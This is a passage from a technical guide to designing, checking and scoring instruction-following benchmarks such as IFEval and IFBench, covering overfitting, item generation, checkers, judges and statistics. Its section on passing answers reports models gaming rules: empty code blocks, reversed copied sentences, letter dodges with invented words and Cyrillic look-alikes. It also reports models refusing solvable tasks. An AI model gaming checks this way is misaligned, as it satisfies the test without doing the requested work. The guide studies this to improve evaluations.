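Pyatkin and colleagues read the gap as a sign that most models had overfitted, meaning they had learned the particular rules in IFEval and not the general skill. But they also deliberately chose difficult rules for IFBench, so models might have scored lower on it even if nobody had trained on IFEval. The gap alone therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

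Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained copies of a model on a fixed set of other rules plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval rule types. Training on all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types made much less difference to the IFBench score, which suggests that practice on IFEval's rules mostly helped with those same rules.

Another experiment changed only the numbers in the rules between training and test. For example, a rule might limit an answer to 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked at least as well as training on the test's range alone.

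Some skill carried over to rules left out of training. The IFEval score barely changed when the researchers removed every rule about capital letters or every rule about layout from the training. It fell most when they removed the rules about length or keywords.

Pyatkin and colleagues also released 29 further rule types for training, called IFTrain. They trained an earlier stage of Tülu 3 on these together with IFEval's types:

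| Share of rules met or items passed (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench rules about words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench rules about sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench rules about counts | 45.3 | 53.1 |

More variety in training evidently helped, but the table probably overstates how well the skill transfers to new rules, because several IFTrain types closely resemble IFBench types. For instance, IFTrain has a rule that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires ten palindromes. Both lists also include a rule, in nearly the same words, that puts a keyword at a given position in a given sentence.

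LIFT-Bench is less similar to IFTrain, and training on IFTrain barely improved scores on it. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on IFTrain. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its LIFT-Bench score rose only from 42.3% to 45.1%. One possible explanation is that the training transferred poorly. Another is that it made the model's answers too short to cover everything LIFT-Bench requires of a document. On a separate set of prompts, the median answer fell from 114 words to 28.5.

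Scores on IFBench have risen a great deal since 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its own measurements on its page *IFBench Benchmark*. In late November 2026, the top score there was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3, a model made by Elon Musk's AI company. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%.

Models have surely improved, but IFBench's rules and checkers have also been public for more than a year, so IFBench now has the same weakness as IFEval. A tester who wants to measure rule-following in new situations needs some rule types that have never been published, and should keep them away from any model developer. Withholding some number ranges and topics is also worthwhile. Goldstein and colleagues assigned each topic to either training or testing and kept it there in every version of their items.

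### Generating items by program

Writing hundreds of items by hand is slow, and the published ones eventually end up in training data. A program can produce fresh items whenever the tester needs them. Vasileva's works roughly like this:

1. Draw the required number of rule types from the pool.
2. Fill in each rule's letter, word or number from a fixed range.
3. Shuffle the order of the rules.
4. Check whether one answer could meet them all, and start again if not.
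5. Add a topic and write out the prompt.

The fixed ranges keep the rules equally hard however many there are. If items with eight rules required 200 words and items with two rules required 50, a lower score on the eight-rule items would be hard to interpret. Vasileva used targets of 40 to 60 words throughout.

Shuffling matters because a model may give more weight to the first or last rule in a list. If "no e" always came last, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its position. Purpura and colleagues went further than shuffling. They generated 765,472 prompts and picked 4,000 in which each rule appeared about equally often at every list length and at every position.

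A program that generates items can also generate controls for each one: a copy with one rule missing, a copy with one letter changed and a copy with different wording.

The fourth step is the most difficult. Some clashes are obvious, such as a ban on the letter e combined with a requirement to use the word "telephone". Others take some arithmetic to spot. Six sentences of at least ten words each can't fit into exactly 50 words. Three paragraphs of at least two sentences each need at least six sentences, but an acrostic that spells SPARK with the first letters of its sentences allows only five.

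LIFT-Bench has no general check of this kind, so an awkward pair of rules got into its ice hockey item. The history section must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. The rules don't strictly contradict each other, but the German word is "Turnier", so a model can comply only by putting English words into its German.

The more rules an item has, the more likely it is that two of them clash. Vasileva estimated the share of random combinations that the program had to reject:

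| Rules in the item | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations rejected | 32% | 61% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

The program can keep drawing until it has enough items, but the items it keeps are no longer a fair sample of the pool, because rules that clash with many others become rare. Suppose that one rule in a pool of 36 clashes with twelve others, and that there are no other clashes. Before any rejections, that rule would appear in one in nine of the four-rule items and one in three of the twelve-rule items. Afterwards, it appears in about one in 31 of the four-rule items and one in 620 of the twelve-rule items. Twelve-rule items therefore differ from four-rule items in the mix of rules they contain, as well as in the number.

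Vasileva checked for one consequence of this and found that rules from short and long lists did not differ significantly in average difficulty when tested alone. This is reassuring, but rules that are equally hard alone can still behave differently in combination. A safer design is to generate compatible sets of twelve rules and make the shorter items by deleting rules from them. Every length then draws on the same rules, although the results apply only to rules that are compatible with each other.

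Rejecting items for other reasons can also distort the sample. Goldstein and colleagues dropped any item that failed at some stage of generation, which removed 10% of test topics for documents without sections and 34% for long documents. The long and short documents in LIFT-Bench therefore don't cover quite the same topics.

### Listing the valid answers

When the answer is a single word, the tester can do better than check that an answer exists. A short program can list all of them. If `words` holds a dictionary's word list in lower case, this line of Python finds the valid answers to the running example (Python counts positions from zero, so `w[1]` is the second letter):

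```python
[w for w in words if len(w) == 7 and w[1] == "r" and "e" not in w and w[-1] == "t"]
```

Any large list will return at least these nine words: brought, draught, dropout, drought, fraught, product, protist, transit and wrought.

As well as helping with marking, the list shows, for instance, which answers would still be correct if "no e" became "no o": draught, fraught and transit.

The list also shows whether two versions of the item have similar numbers of solutions. With d as the second letter, the only answers are adamant, adjunct, odorant and perhaps a few obscure words. To find a better match, the program can try every combination of letters and pick patterns with equally many answers that differ in how common those answers are.

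Skipping this step can lead to incorrect scores. Vasileva's test included logic puzzles with clues about people and their pets. In an early version, 106 of the 189 puzzles had more than one solution, but the checker accepted only one, so it marked some correct answers as wrong.

The result depends on the word list. A small list will leave out correct answers such as "protist", a kind of single-celled organism, while a very large one may include strings that few readers would recognise as words. Vasileva rejected a rule about anagrams because checking it would have required a way to tell which strings are English words. The running example has the same weakness, so the tester has to choose a list before running the test and keep to it.

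### Wording that spoils an item

A reasonable answer can be marked wrong if the item is ambiguous. In the running example, "English word" is ambiguous because people disagree about whether proper nouns count. "Brabant", a historical region in Belgium and the Netherlands, has seven letters, an r in second place, no e and a final t, and so does "Prakrit", the name for a group of ancient Indian languages. A model that gives either answer has clearly applied the rules about letters, even if some people wouldn't accept the answer as an English word.

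"Word" is ambiguous in counts as well, because "state-of-the-art" could be one word or four. Vasileva's prompts define a word as anything between two spaces and give "state-of-the-art" and "don't" as examples of single words.

A rule that uses "contains" can be read in several ways. "Strawberry" has three r's, so it contains two r's if the rule means at least two, but not if it means exactly two. "Party" contains "art" as a string of letters but not as a word. A case-sensitive search for "e" will miss the capital E in "Every".

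Published tests also contain ambiguous rules. One IFBench rule requires "every standard punctuation mark" but doesn't list them all. It does name the interrobang, a combined question mark and exclamation mark that many people wouldn't consider standard. A model that leaves out square brackets may have followed its interpretation of the rule.

Here is a clearer version of the running example:

"Give a seven-letter English word that is not a proper noun. The second letter must be r, the last letter must be t, and the word must not contain the letter e. Reply with the word alone, in lower case."

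This wording is longer and less natural, and its last sentence adds a rule about layout. A model that replies "Product." with a capital letter and a full stop has broken the layout rule but met the others, so the tester should record layout separately from the other rules. Before running an item on any model, it is worth asking two or three people to judge some borderline answers to it. If they disagree about whether an answer passes, the item's wording needs more work.

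## Writing the checker and testing it

A checker for the reworded running example needs one test for each clause, a test of the layout, and a dictionary test:

```
check(reply, word_list):
    raw  = reply, without spaces or line breaks at either end
    word = raw in lower case, without asterisks, quotation
           marks or full stops at either end

    layout     = raw is identical to word
    length     = word has exactly 7 characters
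    second     = the 2nd character of word is "r"
    last       = the last character of word is "t"
    no_e       = word does not contain "e"
    dictionary = word is in word_list

    return all six results
```

Returning six results instead of one verdict shows the tester which clause an answer broke. An empty reply passes the test for e because it has no letters, so the program should label empty replies as missing before it tests anything.

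The dictionary test confirms that the answer is a word, and it also detects look-alike letters from other alphabets. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks just like the Latin e, but computers treat the two as different characters. If a model writes "protest" with the Cyrillic letter, the word passes every test except the dictionary test.

If the model replies "The word is product", five of the six tests fail even though the word is right. Longer answers leave more room for mistakes like this. Vasileva audited an early version of the study's checkers, which covered 30 rule types, and found that 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures (10.2%) were questionable. Most of these were good answers that the code had parsed incorrectly.

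### Which part of the reply is the answer

The largest group, 3,721 cases, came from notes that models added to their answers. A model would write an essay without the letter j and then add a note saying it had avoided "j". The checker treated the note as part of the essay and reported a failure. Notes like this caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the forbidden-letter rule.

The usual remedy is to have the model put its answer between two tags and to test only the text between them. Vasileva did this, but some models quoted the instruction about the tags before they answered. The code took the first pair of tags it found, so it scored the quotation instead of the answer. This affected at least 7,581 results before Vasileva changed the code to take the last pair.

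Other models left the tags out. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of its replies. When the tags were missing, the checker tested the whole reply, including any working text, and often reported several failures at once. The tester should count missing tags separately, because leaving them out breaks an instruction but doesn't show whether the model can avoid a letter.

Refusals also need their own label, because the model hasn't attempted the task. In 989 of the 5,267 failures on Vasileva's forbidden-letter rule, the model explained that it couldn't do the task and used the forbidden letter in the explanation. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were of this kind.

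### Words, sentences and characters

A checker that counts words has to define them. Take the sentence "Don't buy the state-of-the-art rod – it's overpriced."

| What counts as a word | Number of words |
|---|---|
| Anything between spaces | 8 |
| Any unbroken run of letters | 12 |
| A run of letters that may include hyphens and apostrophes | 7 |

The first definition counts the dash as a word. Any of the three definitions works if the prompt states it and the checker applies it.

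Hyphens matter for other rules too. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on rules spread over a conversation, describes a poem in which the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The checker rejected the poem, though a reader who counts "Sea-light" as two words would accept that link.

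Programs often find sentences by splitting the text wherever a space follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This turns "Dr. Lee fishes" into two sentences. It also breaks up numbered lists, because "1." looks like the end of a sentence. Vasileva traced 379 questionable failures to this problem with lists. Code and tables caused similar trouble. The simplest fix is to ask for plain prose without lists.

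For letter rules, the checker should first convert everything to lower case. It also needs a policy on accents. Most readers would say that "café" breaks a ban on e, but a search for "e" can miss the é. Computers can store é either as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen, but the search finds only the second. Standard functions can convert é to the two-part form so that the search always finds it.

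That conversion doesn't affect Cyrillic look-alikes. To catch them, the tester can list the characters that an answer may contain and have the checker flag all others. The list should include both straight and curly apostrophes, or the checker will flag ordinary words like "don't".

Formatting marks caused 892 of the questionable failures in Vasileva's audit. Chat models often put asterisks around text to make it bold and a "#" in front of a heading. When a rule required sentences to start with a certain letter, the checker treated "# History" as starting with "#". Some models put the first letters of an acrostic in bold, and the checker treated the asterisks as the first characters of the lines. Vasileva's later version removes bold, italic and heading marks before testing.

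However, a tester shouldn't forgive every formatting difference. In 101 cases, models broke the rule as written by using asterisks as bullets when the prompt had asked for dashes.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval deals with introductions and formatting marks by reporting two scores. Strict scoring tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also tests versions with the first line, the last line, the asterisks, or any combination of these removed. The rule counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, meets it. Removing the first and last lines gets rid of openings such as "Sure, here it is:" and closings such as "Hope this helps."

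Strict scoring fails some good answers, but loose scoring can also be wrong. For example, it passes a poem that breaks a ban on the letter e only in its last line, because one of the versions it checks leaves that line out. IFEval's code also tests each rule separately, so a reply can pass one rule on one version and another rule on a different version, even if no single version meets both.

Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench, which has the same two kinds of score. Loose scoring raised the share of items passed by 0.7 to 6 percentage points. Qwen3.5 27B was slightly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B on the strict score and slightly behind on the loose one, although differences that small could be chance in a test of 300 items.

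A tester who uses loose scoring should also publish the strict score. Tags and strict scoring work better for short answers, because removing the first or last line of a one-word reply leaves nothing to test.

### Programs and model judges

Instead of writing a program, a tester can ask a language model to judge whether an answer obeys the rules. The model can judge rules that no simple program can check, such as "use a friendly tone", but it makes many more mistakes than a program does on rules about form.

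*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 6,011 answers that people or scripts had marked rule by rule. Accuracy was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1. A judge has a high F1 for broken rules if it finds most violations and is usually right when it reports one. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.68 for broken rules and 0.91 for followed rules. People scored 0.74 and 0.92 on the same task.

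The answers followed about 75% of the rules, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85, not far below the 0.91. The score for broken rules is a better measure of whether a judge can replace a checker. Judges were also more accurate on rules about numbers and format, which a program can often check, than on rules about style or social situation.

Judges also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same answers on matters such as tone and audience. Any two agreed on 93% to 95% of verdicts, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, because most verdicts were passes. The share of tasks that a model passed shifted by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on one benchmark moved by up to 2% even when the same judge marked the same answers,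 using different random seeds.

It is possible to combine the two methods. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system called NSVIF that works like this:

1. A language model splits the prompt into separate rules and writes a logical formula that connects them, such as "A and B" or "A or B".
2. The model sorts the rules into those that code can check and those that depend on meaning.
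3. It writes a short program for each rule that code can check and a question for a judge model for each of the others.
4. A logic solver, which is software that works out whether a formula holds, combines the results into one verdict.

Su and colleagues compared this with other methods on 820 answers, of which 391 followed every rule and 429 broke at least one. GPT-4.1 did the language model's work in every method:

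| Method | Bad answers passed (of 429) | Good answers failed (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, basic prompt | 347 | 2 |
| One judge, prompt tuned by software | 41 | 173 |
| Three judge roles that debate | 117 | 60 |
| A separate judgment on each rule | 81 | 49 |
| Programs for form, judge for meaning | 23 | 18 |

With the basic prompt, the judge passed 81% of the bad answers. Many of these had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words, and the judge, GPT-4.1, tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. Tuning the prompt made it stricter, but it then failed 44% of the good answers. Judging each rule separately helped a lot, and programs removed most of the remaining errors. Newer models are surely better judges than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but a program can count words exactly.

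NSVIF passed 23 bad answers, all because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program. The system also depends on a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than a simple judge, partly because the model used code to check topics, for instance by searching for the word "education".

A tester who chooses the rules in advance can avoid most of these problems by writing each program once and running it directly on the saved replies. The judge then has to answer only questions about meaning.

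### Answers that pass without honouring the rule

Some answers meet the letter of a rule but not its purpose, and Vasileva looked for these among the answers that passed. One rule required an exact number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passes the blocks were empty. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Vasileva's specification requires non-empty blocks, but the checker accepted empty ones.

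It may be unfair to call this cheating, because the test item was partly at fault. The rule as worded in the prompt didn't require the blocks to have any content, and the prompts were for short texts on topics such as renewable energy, where there is no obvious code to include.

Another rule required the word counts of successive sentences to read the same forwards and backwards, as in 8, 12, 20, 12, 8. In 19.4% of the passing responses, the model had copied its earlier sentences in reverse order, which guarantees matching counts. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passing responses, and the Claude models did it in at most 8% of theirs.

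Llama passed one item with seven sentences, the last three of which repeated the first three. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences, counted their words and revised them, but failed because two pairs differed by one word. Llama's answer does meet the rule, so a tester who wants original sentences has to ask for them.

Models can get around letter rules in other ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of making a small model, Mistral 7B, write lipograms, which are texts without a given letter. One method was ordinary constrained decoding, in which software blocks tokens that break the rule. With this method, the model avoided i by giving measurements in "unches", and avoided a partly by using Cyrillic letters. The paper also lists unnecessary accents, excessive dropping of letters and answers in a foreign language as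 ways around the rule. The model was old and the software forced it to avoid the letter, so these results don't show how often current models do this unprompted.

The "AAA" program scored points on IFEval for a similar reason. Zhou and Shbita found that it passed mainly on rules about form, such as letter frequency, because IFEval rarely checks whether an answer makes sense.

### A second check for sense and relevance

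Once an answer has met the rules, a second check should test whether it is also a sensible response to the request. Programs can do part of this. For the sentence about fish, the minimum length and required word suggested earlier will catch "AAA", and a dictionary test on every word will catch "unches", Cyrillic look-alikes and most foreign words. The dictionary test will also flag many names, so a person should look at the flagged words before failing an answer. Comparing the sentences with each other will catch copies like Llama's.

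A person or a model judge has to do the rest. Zhou and Shbita recommend giving judges specific, narrow criteria. For the fish task, the question could be "Is this an understandable English sentence about fish?" It is better to leave out the letter rule so that the judge doesn't try to check it too. The sentence doesn't have to be elegant, because avoiding e often makes English sound stiff.

Melcer and colleagues separated quality from compliance in a similar way. They asked four AI researchers to rate 100 answers for quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the answers followed the rule. The raters also scored from 1 to 3 how well each answer kept to the rule's intent. With constrained decoding, no answer contained the forbidden letter, but the average score for intent was only 2.32. The team's own method scored 2.84.

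Some raters gave answers low intent scores just for being very short, though the instructions hadn't mentioned length. Testers should tell raters how to score such answers. They should also report both how many answers met the rules and how many of those made sense, because a single combined score wouldn't show why an answer failed.

### Validating the checker

The tester should validate the checker before trusting any scores:

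1. Write several answers that should pass, and confirm that they do.
2. For each clause, write a near miss that breaks only that clause, and confirm that the checker reports only that failure.
3. Write a reference answer for every item, have a person confirm that it is right, and run the checker on it.
4. Run a few models, and read a random sample of passes and failures for each rule.
5. After any change to the checker, repeat the first three steps and rescore the saved replies.

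For the running example, the first two steps could use these replies:

| Reply | Tests it should fail |
|---|---|
| product | none |
| wrought | none |
| bright | length |
| instant | second letter |
| bracing | last letter |
| protest | no e |
| trandit | dictionary |
| brabant | dictionary, because it is a name |
| protest, with a Cyrillic e | dictionary |
| Product. | layout |

Inspecting real replies by hand finds errors that nobody thought to test for. When Vasileva expanded the test to 36 rule types, a model judge reread small samples of answers that had narrowly failed, and people checked every error it reported. For a rule about putting things in order, about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in a format that the code couldn't read. Fixing another bug, which affected logic puzzles, would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on them from 15% to 59%.

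A tester needs to read passes as well as failures, because empty code blocks and copied sentences turn up only among the passes. If the tester reads $n$ randomly chosen passes and finds no mistakes, the true error rate among passes is probably below about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). After sixty passes with no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Another way to test a checker is to include items with contradictory rules, which no answer can satisfy. Vasileva included 444 of these, and no answer passed any of them. But the same checkers accepted empty code blocks, so Vasileva's conclusion that they are "airtight" is too strong.

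Reference answers show that an item is solvable and that the checker can accept a correct answer. Without them, if every model fails a rule, the checker may be broken. One rule in ComplexIF requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed it in all 369 attempts. Xu and colleagues could rule out a broken checker only because two Gemini models passed it a few times.

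Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had produced at least one answer that passed. This guarantees that the checker accepts the reference answer, but not that the answer is right, so a person should still read it. They later updated their checkers to match the latest IFBench code, and the reference answers to three tasks no longer passed. They kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Three tasks out of 1,245 hardly affect the scores, but repairing or dropping them would be safer, because the checker may no longer accept any answer to them.

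## Running the test and scoring it

The same model can get very different scores on the same items, depending on how the tester runs it. In Vasileva's study, Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth of 15 models with an output budget of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. With the smaller budget, the model could use up its tokens on working text before finishing its answer.

The ranking may still be unfair to other models. In the published results, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate falls below 50% once an item has three rules. In a later experiment that gave it more room to write, its rate didn't fall below 50% until items had five rules. A tester should give every model the same generous length limit and check how many replies reach it.

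### Settings to fix and report

| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and dates of the run | Companies update models, sometimes under the same name |
| System prompt | Full text, or "none" | These standing instructions, which come before the user's message, may conflict with the item's rules |
| Tools | Which ones were on | A model that can run code can count letters exactly |
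| Reasoning effort | The level, and the typical number of tokens used | One company's "high" may mean far more working text than another's |
| Temperature | The value, or "default" | It affects how much answers vary between runs |
| Output budget | The limit, and the share of replies that reached it | A low limit cuts answers off |

These settings are easier to control through a company's developer interface than through its app. An app adds its own system prompt and may choose which model answers, which is why the "seventeen" question went to an older model than the user expected.

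Even the developer interface doesn't offer every setting for every model. Vasileva lists temperature zero for all 15 models but notes that GPT-5.5 rejects the temperature setting, so that model presumably ran at its default. The tester should record such exceptions.

Open models, which anyone can download, also need entries for the software that ran them and the numerical precision. Lower precision saves memory by rounding the model's internal values, which can change its answers. In SyntaxBench, Larni and colleagues ran Gemma4-31B at 16 bits per value, Qwen3.6-27B at 8 and GPT-OSS-20B at about 4. Any difference in their scores could be partly due to rounding.

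*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), a study of simulated users, is a good example of thorough reporting. It gives the temperature (0.7), the random seed and the output limit (12 tokens), and its published files list the exact model revisions and the hardware. Twelve tokens are enough for a one-word answer, but a model in reasoning mode would use them up before answering.

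### Refusals and cut-off answers

A model can fail an item without ever breaking a rule in a real attempt. The tester should therefore give every reply one of these labels:

1. **Passed:** the answer meets every rule.
2. **Broke a rule:** the model finished an answer, but it fails at least one rule.
3. **Refused:** the model declined or said that the task was impossible.
4. **Cut off:** the reply reached the output budget before the answer was complete.
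5. **Unreadable:** the reply is complete, but the checker can't find an answer in it.

A lost connection or a server error isn't a reply, so the tester should rerun that item and note how often this happened.

Refusals can make up a large share of a model's failures. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable items they failed. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

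A single failure count doesn't show this difference. On the forbidden-letter rule, Llama 3.1 405B failed about as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's failures were mostly refusals. Llama attempted the task every time and failed by using the forbidden letter, so it evidently had trouble avoiding letters.

The main score should still count refusals as failures, because a user who asked for a sentence didn't get one. A second score can leave them out. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 items, breaks a rule on 40, refuses 30 and reaches the output budget on 10. Its pass rate is 60% across all 200 items and 75% across the 160 attempts it completed.

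The second figure should never appear alone, because a model can raise it by refusing the hard items. A model that attempted only the 20 easiest items and passed them all would score 100%.

Larni and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong and report how common they are, while the simulated-user study leaves them out of its percentages. Leaving them out is defensible when the aim is to learn which of two options a model prefers, but a compliance test should count them as failures.

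When an answer was cut off, Vasileva's code scored whatever the model had written by then. This is too generous for a ban on a letter, since a shorter text has fewer chances to break it, and too harsh for a required word count. It is better to fail the whole answer and label it as cut off. Most developer interfaces return the reason a reply ended, so a program can add the label. If more than a few percent of any model's replies are cut off, the tester should raise the output limit and rerun every model, not just the one that reached it.

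Items with several rules need two scores. The all-rules pass rate is the share of items on which the answer meets every rule. The per-rule pass rate is the share of rules met, averaged over all items, and it helps show where the failures come from.

### Why one run is not enough

Because a chat model draws its tokens at random, its score can change from one run to the next. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI agents on finding the causes of faults. One agent, running on a model called Luna, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three runs with the same settings. A rival agent on the same model scored between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have made either one look better.

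Repeated runs allow three different scores. Suppose that there are $N$ items and $n$ runs of each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model passes item $i$ in run $j$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{at-least-once score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}$$

$$\text{every-time score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}$$

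The average score estimates how often a single answer will be right. The at-least-once score is the share of items the model passes in one or more runs, so it shows what the model can do. The every-time score is the share of items the model passes in every run. It matters most to someone who uses the answers without checking them.

Models with the same average can differ widely on the other two scores. Here are three imaginary models after ten runs:

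| Model's behaviour | Average | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of passing on every item | 95% | almost 100% | 60% |
| Always right on 95% of items, always wrong on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Always right on 90% of items, right half the time on the rest | 95% | almost 100% | 90% |

The 60% in the first row is $0.95^{10}$. That model can do every item but slips at random, so asking again will usually fix a failure. The model in the second row will fail the same items however often the tester asks, so the tester should look for what those items have in common.

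In the fault-finding study, the main advantage of the more capable model, Sol, over Luna was consistency. The share of cases that an agent solved at least once in three runs was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol. But the share that an agent solved in some runs and not in others was 7–8% with Sol, compared with 32–36% with Luna.

The every-time score can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds runs, so it means nothing without the number of runs. To compare tests of different lengths, a tester can estimate the score for a smaller number. If a model passes an item in $c$ of $n$ runs, the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, are all passes is

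$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For an item with nine passes in ten runs, the estimate for five runs is 126/252, or 0.5. Averaging these estimates over all items gives the estimated every-time score for five runs. The every-time score often appears in papers as pass^k and the at-least-once score as pass@k, which are easy to confuse.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt with no failures in a few samples may still have some chance of failing. For instance, a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time.

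Each run should start in a new conversation, or the model may copy its earlier answer. The test should use the same temperature that users get. At temperature zero, the runs will mostly repeat each other, so the every-time score will be close to the average even if the model is unreliable in normal use.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around the every-time score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers tested 18 models.

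*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. The main score is based on four attempts at each prompt, and a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right. The score therefore depends on both getting the same prompt right repeatedly and coping with small changes to it, which a tester may want to measure separately.

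The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged only 85.8% on the every-time score for families. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. When one success was enough, the top five all scored 100%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve scored 99.3% to 100% by that measure.

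Rojas also writes that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. Astra gave at least one wrong answer out of 16 in 7.6% of families, which doesn't mean it got 7.6% of questions wrong. Faisal gives Astra's single-try accuracy as 97.8%, or about one wrong answer in 45.

Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have done so in only about 70% ($0.978^{16}$). Its errors were therefore concentrated in a few families, so Astra is closer to the second imaginary model than to the first.

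Only 21 of the benchmark's 136 families test rule-following. Thirteen of these (52 prompts) test prohibitions and formatting instructions that go against what a model would naturally write, and the other eight (32 prompts) test handling symbols strictly by rule. Misreading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model can avoid the letter e.

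The score also isn't the failure rate on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it makes failures more common than in a random sample of easy questions. Four of the five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the selection may also have worked against those companies' newer models.

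Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores. A fair comparison of reliability would require people, like the models, to answer all 16 prompts in a family.

### How precise a small test is

Suppose that a model passes 180 of 200 items in one run. Its pass rate is 90%, but another 200 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For a pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ items, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

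$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 180 passes in 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%. Halving its width would take about four times as many items.

The $3/n$ rule for hand-checking passes also applies to a perfect result, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 items can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%.

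These calculations assume that the results are independent, and repeated runs of one item are not independent. Twenty items run ten times each also give 200 replies, but if the model always passes 18 items and always fails the other two, the extra runs add no information about new items. The interval should then be based on 18 passes in 20, which gives about 70% to 97%.

A bootstrap handles this problem without requiring the tester to know how closely the runs agree:

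1. Draw items at random from the test until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same item to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the runs of each item that comes up, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If the test has groups of related items, the first step should draw whole groups. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Humanity's First Exam does this with its families.

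The choice of what to draw can greatly change the interval. Larni and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on six tasks to get an overall score, then drew from the six tasks instead of the individual items. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.818, with an interval from 0.512 to 0.989. The interval is so wide because the model did very badly on one task. Its width reflects how much the score depends on the selection of tasks and has little to do with how precisely the test measured each one.

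### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. Suppose that model A passes 180 of 200 items and model B passes 170:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 165 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 15 |

Only the 20 items that one model passes and the other fails help to show which is better. Both models pass 165 of the remaining items and fail 15. Of the 20, A passes 15 and B passes 5. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would come up about 4% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually treat a value under 5% as evidence of a real difference.

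This method is called McNemar's test. Ignoring the pairing and comparing only 180/200 with 170/200 would give a p-value of about 13%, because differences in item difficulty would be treated as noise. The tester should publish the two counts, 15 and 5, along with the p-value, since the counts show the size of the difference.

The same test works for one model under two conditions, such as an item with "no e" and its control without the rule. If each item is run more than once, it should count only once in the test. The tester can compare whether each model passed the item on every run, or bootstrap the difference between the average scores.

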